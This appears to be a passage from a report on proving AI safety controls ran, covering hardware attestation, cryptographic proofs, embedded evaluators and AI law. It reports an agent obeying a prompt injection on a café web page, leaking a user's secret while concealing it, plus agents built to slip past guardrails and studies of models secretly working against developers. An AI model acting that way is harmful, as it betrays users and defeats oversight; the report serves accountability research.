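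All this shows which program the machine loaded, but the hospital's dispute is about one answer. A system can link each answer to the program by obtaining a new attestation every time. Alternatively, the program can create its own signing key inside the TEE when it starts, have the hardware attest to that key once, and then sign each answer with it. 0G (2026), another company in this market, announced a service of the second kind in March.

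### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use attestation to show that a guardrail handled a particular answer. They consider a developer who runs a public AI agent and says a well-known open-source guardrail checks it. The developer won't let users inspect the system because the agent's instructions are a trade secret. The method has six steps.

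1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings into a wrapper program. Everything the agent receives, sends or asks other software to do must pass through this wrapper, and its code is public.
2. The TEE loads the wrapper and measures it. Call the measurement *m*.
3. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so it can stay secret.
4. A user sends a question *x*. The agent works on it under the guardrail's supervision, and the wrapper releases an answer *r*.
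5. The wrapper calculates *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and the hardware signs a document containing *m* and *d*.
6. The user checks the signature with the TEE maker's public key, compares *m* with the hash of the public code, and compares *d* with the hash of the question sent and the answer received.

If a developer weakens the guardrail, *m* changes, and if they alter the answer afterwards, *d* changes. Editing the document to hide either change invalidates the signature.

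If the hospital's supplier had used this system, a valid document for the nurse's question would have established the first three of the five claims in their dispute: that the filter existed, that its settings were the agreed ones (because they were part of the measured program), and that it ran on this request. In Bull and Watson's terms, the document is hard evidence because the supplier can obtain it only by running the program.

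Jin and colleagues built a working version with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and reply to people on chat services such as Telegram. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. To test the checks, they changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times, and the agent's answer 100 times. The checks caught every change. This is expected from the mathematics of hashes and signatures, so the result mainly shows that the team wrote the checking software correctly. They did not attack the TEE itself.

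The protection slowed the agent and its guardrails by 25% to 38%. In one set of tests, the average time to write a reply rose from about 2.1 seconds to 2.8. Creating the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are approximate. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times the $0.0104 for the small one that would have been enough without a TEE, mostly because the whole guardrail system has to fit in the enclave's memory. The larger machine still costs only about $140 a month.

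### What a valid proof leaves open

A guardrail can run exactly as promised and still let a dangerous answer through. For content safety, Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. On a set of real conversations, 59% of the messages it flagged were actually unsafe (its precision), and it flagged 54% of the unsafe ones (its recall). The F1 score combines the two figures and is high only if both are:

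F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 0.56

A perfect filter would score 1. At this recall, the filter would miss about 46 of every 100 unsafe messages, and all 46 could carry a valid proof. A fact-checking guardrail did better at spotting false answers, with an F1 of 0.76. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

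A dishonest developer can make this worse by studying the guardrail's code, which users must be able to check, and designing the agent to phrase harmful answers in ways the filter misses. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting genuine proofs. The private agent might also interfere with the guardrail if the wrapper lets it run commands inside the TEE. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only written instructions, which the machine can't execute as a program.

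The models in the experiment ran outside the TEE. The agent's answers came from GPT-5.1 over an ordinary internet connection, and Llama Guard's verdicts came through the routing service OpenRouter. The attestation therefore covered the program that asked for a verdict and acted on the reply, but not the model that gave the verdict. If the host had substituted a cheaper model for Llama Guard, every proof would still have been valid. The wrapper can confirm that it has reached the genuine OpenRouter, but the user has to decide whether to trust what is running there.

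The Telegram version had another gap, because its signed document covered the answer but not the question. "Give 10 ml" might be correct for an adult and dangerous for a four-year-old, so a hospital would need the hash to cover both. The agent also wrote out its answer for the attestation before sending its reply to the user. In the example conversation that Jin and colleagues print, the two texts start with slightly different words. They may have edited the conversation for publication, but a user who saw such a mismatch in practice should reject the proof.

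### Linking a model to its audit, and data to a record

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses TEEs to connect the model a customer is using with the results of an earlier safety test. The supplier may first make a compressed copy of the model inside a TEE, which signs a statement that the copy came from the original. The supplier then sends the encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions. Neither can see the other's material. The TEE runs the test, signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result in a public log. When customers later use the model, another TEE runs it only if its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed document that links it to the question, the model and the audit score.

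A supplier that can't see the test questions can't tune its system to them. If a hospital's auditor tested the filter in this way with secret questions about children's doses, each receipt could show both that the filter ran and how often it had blocked such questions in the audit. That would partly support the fourth claim, that the control worked. But the block rate would be an average, and would be weak evidence of how the filter handles questions unlike the auditor's. Schnabl and colleagues also expect such documents to be useful in court. After an accident, for example, the operator of a self-driving car could prove that the car was running the model that had passed the audit.

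Their prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed Llama model with eight billion parameters, or weights, on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens, or word fragments, per second. A GPU without a TEE produced 202. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on the GPU. The TEE was therefore 2.2 times as expensive as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (Schnabl and colleagues give the second figure as 21.7, but by their own prices that is the ordinary processor's cost relative to the GPU's.)

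GPUs with built-in TEE support have since removed most of this penalty. NVIDIA reports that its newer chips run at up to 98% of their normal speed with the protection on, and that up to eight of them can work together. *OpenPcc* (2026), a study of an open-source system on an older NVIDIA chip, found that the system's checks added less than 10% to the chip's computing time per request, excluding any slowdown from the TEE hardware. A supplier could now run both the filter and the main model inside the TEE, which would close the gap in the OpenClaw experiment.

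Sometimes a customer wants to know what data left the TEE. An agent that searches the web has to send part of a user's request to other companies, and a supplier may need some information to investigate abuse. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called "confine or declare". Before the system sends out anything derived from a user's data, it must record the exact content, the recipient and the reason in a ledger that the user can read. The ledger runs in a second TEE, and the first TEE may not send anything until the ledger confirms the entry. Users also check that the system writes to the same ledger they are reading, because a supplier could otherwise show them a different one.

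In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number and told it not to share it. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address without mentioning it, and the agent obeyed. Its reply gave only the opening hours, but the ledger held the outgoing message containing the secret. The ledger did not prevent the leak, but the user could use it to discover and prove the leak.

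Keeping the record increased the average time for 723 test tasks by 0.44%, and all 13,402 outgoing requests matched an entry. A supplier could apply the same rule to a filter by making the system record each verdict before releasing the answer. However, signed entries alone would not prove that no request was left out.

### Proof without trusted hardware

Cryptographers have an alternative that doesn't require the customer to trust any chip. The supplier publishes a commitment to a model, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that those weights, applied to the customer's question, produce that answer. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

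A customer can check billions of calculations without repeating them. Roughly speaking, the supplier encodes the whole calculation as a polynomial, so that even a single wrong step produces a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *k* agree at no more than *k* points, so if the customer tests a point chosen at random from vastly more than *k* possibilities, a false calculation will almost certainly fail.

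A proof is quick to check but takes a lot of computing to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a system called zkLLM on a Llama model with seven billion parameters, where it took 388 seconds to create a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used ordinary processors and much smaller models from the GPT-2 family, and proofs for just 16 tokens took between 104 and 526 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by model layer into pieces of under four kilobytes each, but the part of the model that relates words to one another takes longer to prove as models grow.

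The newest systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026), published in November, reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, a proof covering 1,000 tokens would take roughly 15 to 25 seconds, whereas at zkLLM's rate it would take 16 minutes. Part of the improvement comes from a more powerful GPU, and *Sable* does not yet hide the model's weights. But it also cites FlashProve, which does hide them and takes 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token. (Some large models use only part of themselves for each token, and the active parameters are the ones they use.)

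Producing the proof is still far more work than answering the question. A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and the GPU that FlashProve uses can do at most about 10¹⁵ a second. Running the model therefore takes at least 0.002 picoseconds per parameter for each token, so the proof could take up to 280 times as long. But a filter can be much smaller than the model it guards. If *Sable*'s rate held for a filter with eight billion parameters reading 500 tokens, the proof would take two to three seconds, which a hospital might accept for questions about medicines.

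Some methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation, then reveals only those along a path through the model. The commitment takes about six milliseconds and the check about 12, but the customer verifies only a sample of the calculation.

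Another approach is to repeat the calculation only when somebody disputes it. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Eigen Labs, describes a system in which the operator puts down a deposit and publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the answer. If someone does, a committee reruns the request inside TEEs and compares the results byte by byte, and the operator loses money if they differ. This works only if the same request always gives exactly the same answer, so everyone has to use the same type of GPU, software versions and settings. It also assumes that honest members hold at least two-thirds of the committee's deposits.

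The hospital could use a much simpler version, since it already has the nurse's question and the model's answer. If the supplier has deposited a copy of the agreed filter with a third party, an expert can run that copy on the question and answer. If it blocks the answer, either the filter did not run that night or the system did not act on its result. If it lets the answer through, the hospital still won't know whether the filter ran, but will know that running it would not have protected the child. This test costs almost nothing and needs no special hardware. It doesn't work for controls that depend on information the hospital never sees, such as an agent's requests to other software. Attestation adds most for those controls.

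### Who must still be trusted

Attestation reduces the number of people a customer has to trust, but the customer still relies on the chip maker to design sound hardware, keep its signing keys secret and certify only genuine chips. Amazon plays this role for its Nitro Enclaves and also runs the cloud. Jin and colleagues regard that as an advantage, because a developer already using Amazon's cloud doesn't need to bring in another organisation. It would do little to reassure a customer in a dispute with Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. However, a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the model or the secret test questions.

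The cloud operator matters too, because it has physical access to the machines. Researchers have found physical attacks that weaken TEEs, and the danger is greatest when the customer doubts the machine's owner. A supplier that rents machines from an unrelated cloud company therefore offers more convincing proof than one that owns them. The operator can also switch a TEE off. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists attacks on availability among the things the company's protections don't cover, along with application flaws and the security of networks and storage outside the TEE.

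The author of the measured program is perhaps the easiest party to overlook. If the wrapper is written to release an answer when the filter fails to respond within two seconds, on a busy night it might release hundreds of unchecked answers. Each would carry a valid signature, because the measured program would be running exactly as written. Someone has to read the code to catch this. Shiina and colleagues expect users to review the code themselves or rely on a trusted auditor, but few hospitals could review it themselves.

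So the hospital may still need an auditor, which raises the same questions about who chooses and pays it. But attestation makes the auditor's work last longer, because a review of a program with a known measurement applies to every request that carries that measurement. Any change to the program produces a new measurement, so the customer can see that the review is out of date. A supplier that improves its filter every week would need weekly reviews or have to ask customers to accept unreviewed versions. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads work on private computing at OpenAI, lists software updates among the unsolved problems of using these methods for safety guardrails.

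### What AI suppliers offer

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI systems while they are in use, including four kinds of cryptographic proof. The ratings, published in September, draw on the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood on 22 May.

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran in a TEE | Near-term (2 to 3 years) |
| Zero-knowledge proof that a model produced an answer | Requires research (5 to 10 years) |
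| Hardware-backed certificate for each answer, covering the question and the model | Requires research (5 to 10 years) |
| Signatures on an agent's requests to other software | Currently deployable |

Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning, and Google also signs the model's requests to other software, so that their own systems can recognise them later. Outsiders can't use these signatures to prove where a message came from, so the last rating is less encouraging than it looks. A second rater rated this method one step lower.

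Ansari thought attested models were held back by suppliers' product decisions rather than missing technology, and later events support this. On 25 November OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service processes requests in "attested confidential environments" that OpenAI's own staff should not be able to read. OpenAI has not said when it will be generally available, and the Chinese news report *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (IT之家) adds that the company had not disclosed how it works. Until OpenAI discloses this, customers can't tell what a measurement would cover.

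Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards instead store data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys and send automatic monitoring warnings directly to the customer, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). This gives the customer more evidence about its own staff's conduct, but it isn't attestation of the model or its filters.

Other large companies started earlier. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong essay, says Apple, Google and Meta already run private AI services of this kind, and Shiina and colleagues mention one from Microsoft. Phala's *Inférence privée* lists seven smaller suppliers of attested models, including Tinfoil, Privatemode and Fortanix. They serve models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3. Phala and 0G also provide signed records for individual answers, which are close to the certificates that Ansari thought the four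 large companies were years away from offering.

Suppliers sell nearly all of these services as protection for the customer's data. A bank can learn that nobody at the supplier could read its documents and still not know whether a filter checked the answers. The attestation covers a filter only if the supplier includes it in the measured program. Privacy can also make safety monitoring harder, because a supplier that can't read requests can't have its staff look for abuse. OpenAI addresses this with Private Safety Processing, in which software reviews each exchange and sends the company only a limited set of warning signals.

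In August OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, announced TRACE, a project aimed more directly at proof of controls. TRACE is an open format for hardware-backed records of which software ran, which policies it enforced and which tools an agent used. AMD and Intel are among its partners. With a common format, a hospital could compare two suppliers' records without learning two systems. But the hospital's contract would still have to define the policy that the software is recorded as enforcing.

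## Independent assessors inside AI companies, and what the law requires

A signed measurement can show which filter a supplier ran, but somebody still has to judge whether the filter works well and whether the people in charge of it follow their own rules. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outsiders into the company to make such judgements, although no law required it.

Both companies had promised this in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, with embedded evaluators as the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a White House document, as did Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), all six pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator",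 and the document signalled that the government would not regulate them for now.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic chose METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators will see the confidential material and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears the architecture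 could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing.

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It divided the work among four organisations and assigned each a subject. Much of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

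| Assessor | Company | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That one run, in the first phase |
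| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved partway through training, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

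The assessors have much less freedom to talk to people. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

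This restriction matters most for finding out whether staff follow procedure. An assessor who can talk to anyone may hear over lunch that engineers switch off a monitor whenever it slows the system down. Approved staff are less likely to mention this, because they know their employer chose them.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, do let it report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is useful because outsiders normally don't know what a company was asked, so they can't learn anything from its silence.

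### Publication, payment and leaving

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can make METR remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's promise that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, needs approval to publish.

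Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is embarrassing. It may also request a delay. These terms are better than those of a pilot review that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, carried out at OpenAI in July and August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

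METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on donors and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. AI companies have, however, given METR free access to their models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The results in Gujarat support this view, since auditors there reported more honestly once plants stopped choosing and paying them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

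Even an unpaid assessor depends on the company, which decides whether to invite it back. Both arrangements are voluntary, and some of OpenAI's expire within months, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the first six weeks with about eight more in early 2027. A company that ended an assessment early would attract suspicion, but customers would no longer have anyone inside to tell them whether it was justified.

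*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. OpenAI's first phase falls well short of that. thezvi also points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, the check a doubtful customer would care about most.

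### What people can attest and hardware cannot

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) required a judgement that no chip could make. Anthropic had said that its models posed little catastrophic risk. METR agreed, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. To reach that view, the reviewers read a private version of the report and other confidential data, then had to decide what Anthropic's threshold meant in practice. They could have judged in the same way whether a filter's threshold was sensible, or whether a rule requiring two managers to approve changes was more than a formality.

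A reader can't easily check such a judgement, though. On the same day METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to disclose this, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. (McCandlish also said the study was separate from the embedded arrangement, having begun well before it.)

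This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves the public trusting METR's reading of the evidence instead of Anthropic's. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its reading is still more credible than Anthropic's, because METR doesn't sell Claude and has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold.

Embedded assessors can find problems that a company has missed. METR and Redwood's pilot review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, but the reviewers had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they reported.

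But none of these assessors could say whether a filter ran on the nurse's question. At Anthropic that question would be customer data, which METR can't see. Even if METR could see it, it would still have to rely on whatever the supplier's system had recorded that night. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they also won't show whether its classifiers are working on the Pentagon's classified networks. Human assessors are much better suited to reviewing the filter's code and the rules for changing it, with hardware then used to show that the reviewed code handled a particular request.

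### Four levels of assurance

In January, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show readers of an audit report how thorough the audit was. The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust and how much of the company the audit covers. Depending on the audit's level and scope, auditors might need to interview staff and examine a model's internals, its training process, governance records and the allocation of computing power.

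Level 1 was roughly the highest level that AI companies allowed when the paper appeared. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In the hospital's case, the auditor might see the filter's settings and documentation, run some tests, and accept the supplier's word that the tested version is the one in use.

At level 2 the auditor sees more private material, relies less on the company's statements and examines the organisation as a whole. For the hospital, that could mean reading the supplier's change records and incident reports, checking who has permission to alter the filter, and asking night-shift engineers what they do in an outage. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for developers of the most advanced models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

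Auditors at levels 3 and 4 would assume even less. Level 4 requires ruling out serious deception, so the hospital's auditor would have to be confident that the supplier had no second set of logs and no undisclosed server handling some of the requests. Interviews and documents alone couldn't establish that. Records of computing power might reveal a hidden server, but the auditor would need a way to check those records without relying on the supplier. These difficulties help explain why Brundage and colleagues consider both levels out of reach for now.

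By these descriptions, METR's position at Anthropic looks close to level 2, at least for the risks it studies. OpenAI's assessments involve deep access in places but cover separate topics, so they fit level 2 less well.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest a way to handle redactions. The public could get a redacted report while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full one, so that someone besides the auditor and the company's managers could check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They would also add an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain business from more auditing, although the new nonprofit would also expose those organisations to inspection.

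### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act mostly relies on self-attestation. Its high-risk category includes AI systems used for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control. Under Article 43, the suppliers of most of these systems do their own conformity assessment. A supplier checks its quality management, design and documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the system complies, and puts the CE mark on it.

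Some AI systems need an outside assessor. The supplier of a biometric system, such as face recognition, must use an approved assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied official technical standards. AI in a product that already needs outside certification, including many medical devices, goes through that product's certification procedure. If the hospital were in Europe and regulators classed its medicines tool as a medical device, a notified body might have to examine the tool before it went on sale. The supplier would normally choose and pay that body.

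National authorities can check a supplier's self-assessment under the Act by demanding its documentation and, under certain conditions, its source code. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the main dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The new dates would give most suppliers more time before they must assess themselves, but would not change whether they are allowed to do so.

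Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. The Act requires developers of the most powerful ones to test them for large-scale risks, but does not require outside testers. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to testing them internally. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

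The second exception is sensible when there are so few evaluators, but it also gives a reluctant company an incentive not to search hard for one. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, while Meta declined. The Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, a stronger power than any a customer could write into a contract. But the code concerns dangers on the scale of a major cyberattack, and would do little for a hospital that received one wrong answer from a model about a child's dose.

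### What US law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. The law does not require an audit, so a developer that seldom uses third parties could presumably say so and comply.

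SB 53 makes some false self-attestations illegal. A large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This may not deter developers, because the law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so the nurse's case is far outside the definition.

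New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law more closely after amendments. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The act does not require them to hire outside auditors either.

California came close to requiring audits earlier. SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, effectively licensing the evaluators, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. It did not pass that year.

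Congress has not passed a law requiring outside assessment. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have put the Department of Energy in charge of testing advanced models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

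Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and the company has said it will rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi considers the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, another federal proposal. Because the draft would have displaced so much state law, thezvi did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

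Licensing gives someone the power to remove a bad assessor. Without it, a company can switch to a more lenient assessor and still tell customers that a third party has approved its work. But licensing can also create a shortage of assessors, as the Pentagon's certification programme did. A register that is open to anyone competent, and that lets a regulator remove bad assessors, might limit both problems.

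### Whether outside assessment should be compulsory

The best reason for a legal requirement is probably what happened at OpenAI between September and November. Altman promised employee-like access, and the company then negotiated something narrower. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, describes watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were having those conversations at all. The published terms support this complaint, although Balesni has an obvious grievance. A law could set minimum terms, including private interviews with staff and the right to disclose redactions, and could stop companies choosing their own assessors. Some critics cited by Tom's Hardware compare the conflicts of interest in private AI auditing to those in accountancy and want state regulation instead.

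Compulsory assessment would also cover companies that never volunteer. A supplier that invites critics in takes on costs and embarrassment that its competitors avoid, and a hospital comparing two products may notice only that one has a published list of problems.

A small company, however, could not support an arrangement like the one between Anthropic and Accenture. If the law required one of every supplier of hospital software, many would leave the market, and those that stayed would not necessarily be the safest. Lawmakers can limit this problem by requiring such arrangements only for uses above a set level of danger, although some dangerous products come from small companies.

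Secrecy is a harder problem than cost because companies may be right about the harm a leak could do. According to NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. But the same information may be needed to judge a model's risks. Sending the full report to a regulator would reduce the need to publish secrets, but they could also leak from the regulator.

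There may also be too few people to do the work. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If a law required hundreds of audits next year, companies would presumably hire whoever was available, and some of those auditors would only be able to work through a checklist.

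That could leave the public worse informed, because a poor audit with an official stamp may reassure people more than a company's own claims. Even good evaluators are unsure how much their tests mean. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of a test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

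Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim and an accepted way to test it. Cotra argues that companies do not make standardised, clearly verifiable claims about the danger of people losing control of AI systems, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra would rather see companies publish the evidence so that many people can debate it. METR's heavily redacted study shows that companies are far from doing so.

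Apollo proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. This helps with the first problem Cotra raises but not the second. For example, the claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is clear enough but still very hard to test.

Cotra's objection applies much less to ordinary safety controls. An assessor can find out today which version of a filter a supplier runs, what threshold it has set, who can change it, and whether those people followed the procedure last month. The law could require outsiders to check these things in hospitals and other high-stakes settings before there is a science of loss of control.

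## What a record that could settle a dispute would need

A judge deciding what happened to the nurse's question needs a record that a computer made that night and that neither the hospital nor the supplier could have changed since. GLACIS, a company that sells such records to health systems, describes a hospital purchase in which the vendor produced a 40-page architecture diagram, a SOC 2 report and logs of its data traffic, but had no evidence of which guardrails had run on a given patient encounter. GLACIS has a commercial interest in this story, but the story fits what Schmalbach found in the documentation of eight AI platforms. The hospital and its supplier could agree on a better record when they sign the contract.

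### Describing the control and recording each decision

Even a perfect record of which controls ran settles little if the parties never wrote down which ones should have run. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim about an AI system until the parties have specified the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle the claim (and who writes them), and the rule for reaching a verdict.

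A supplier might promise that version 4 of its filter checks every answer, with a threshold of 0.8. To settle a dispute, the promise would also need to state the dates when version 4 applies and require the system to withhold any answer scoring 0.8 or more. Both parties would sign it, and the supplier would deposit a dated copy of each version of the filter with a third party. Otherwise, the supplier could defend an answer from June by citing a filter it wrote in September.

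Proof that version 4 was running all night would not show that it checked the nurse's question. Each decision therefore needs its own receipt, a signed record that a named control made a given decision on a given request. The hospital's receipt would contain the request's number, the time, hashes of the question and the answer, the filter's version, the score and the decision. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), the guidance on such records is that systems should write them as each event happens, not reconstruct them after the task ends.

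An answer can also reach the nurse's screen after a filter has decided to block it, because another program didn't act on the decision. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a format that records these events separately. A Decision record covers the filter's verdict, a Control record covers the sending or arrival of the instruction to block, an Execution record covers what the other program did, and an Effect record covers what somebody observed afterwards. A valid Decision record does not prove what happened at any of the later steps.

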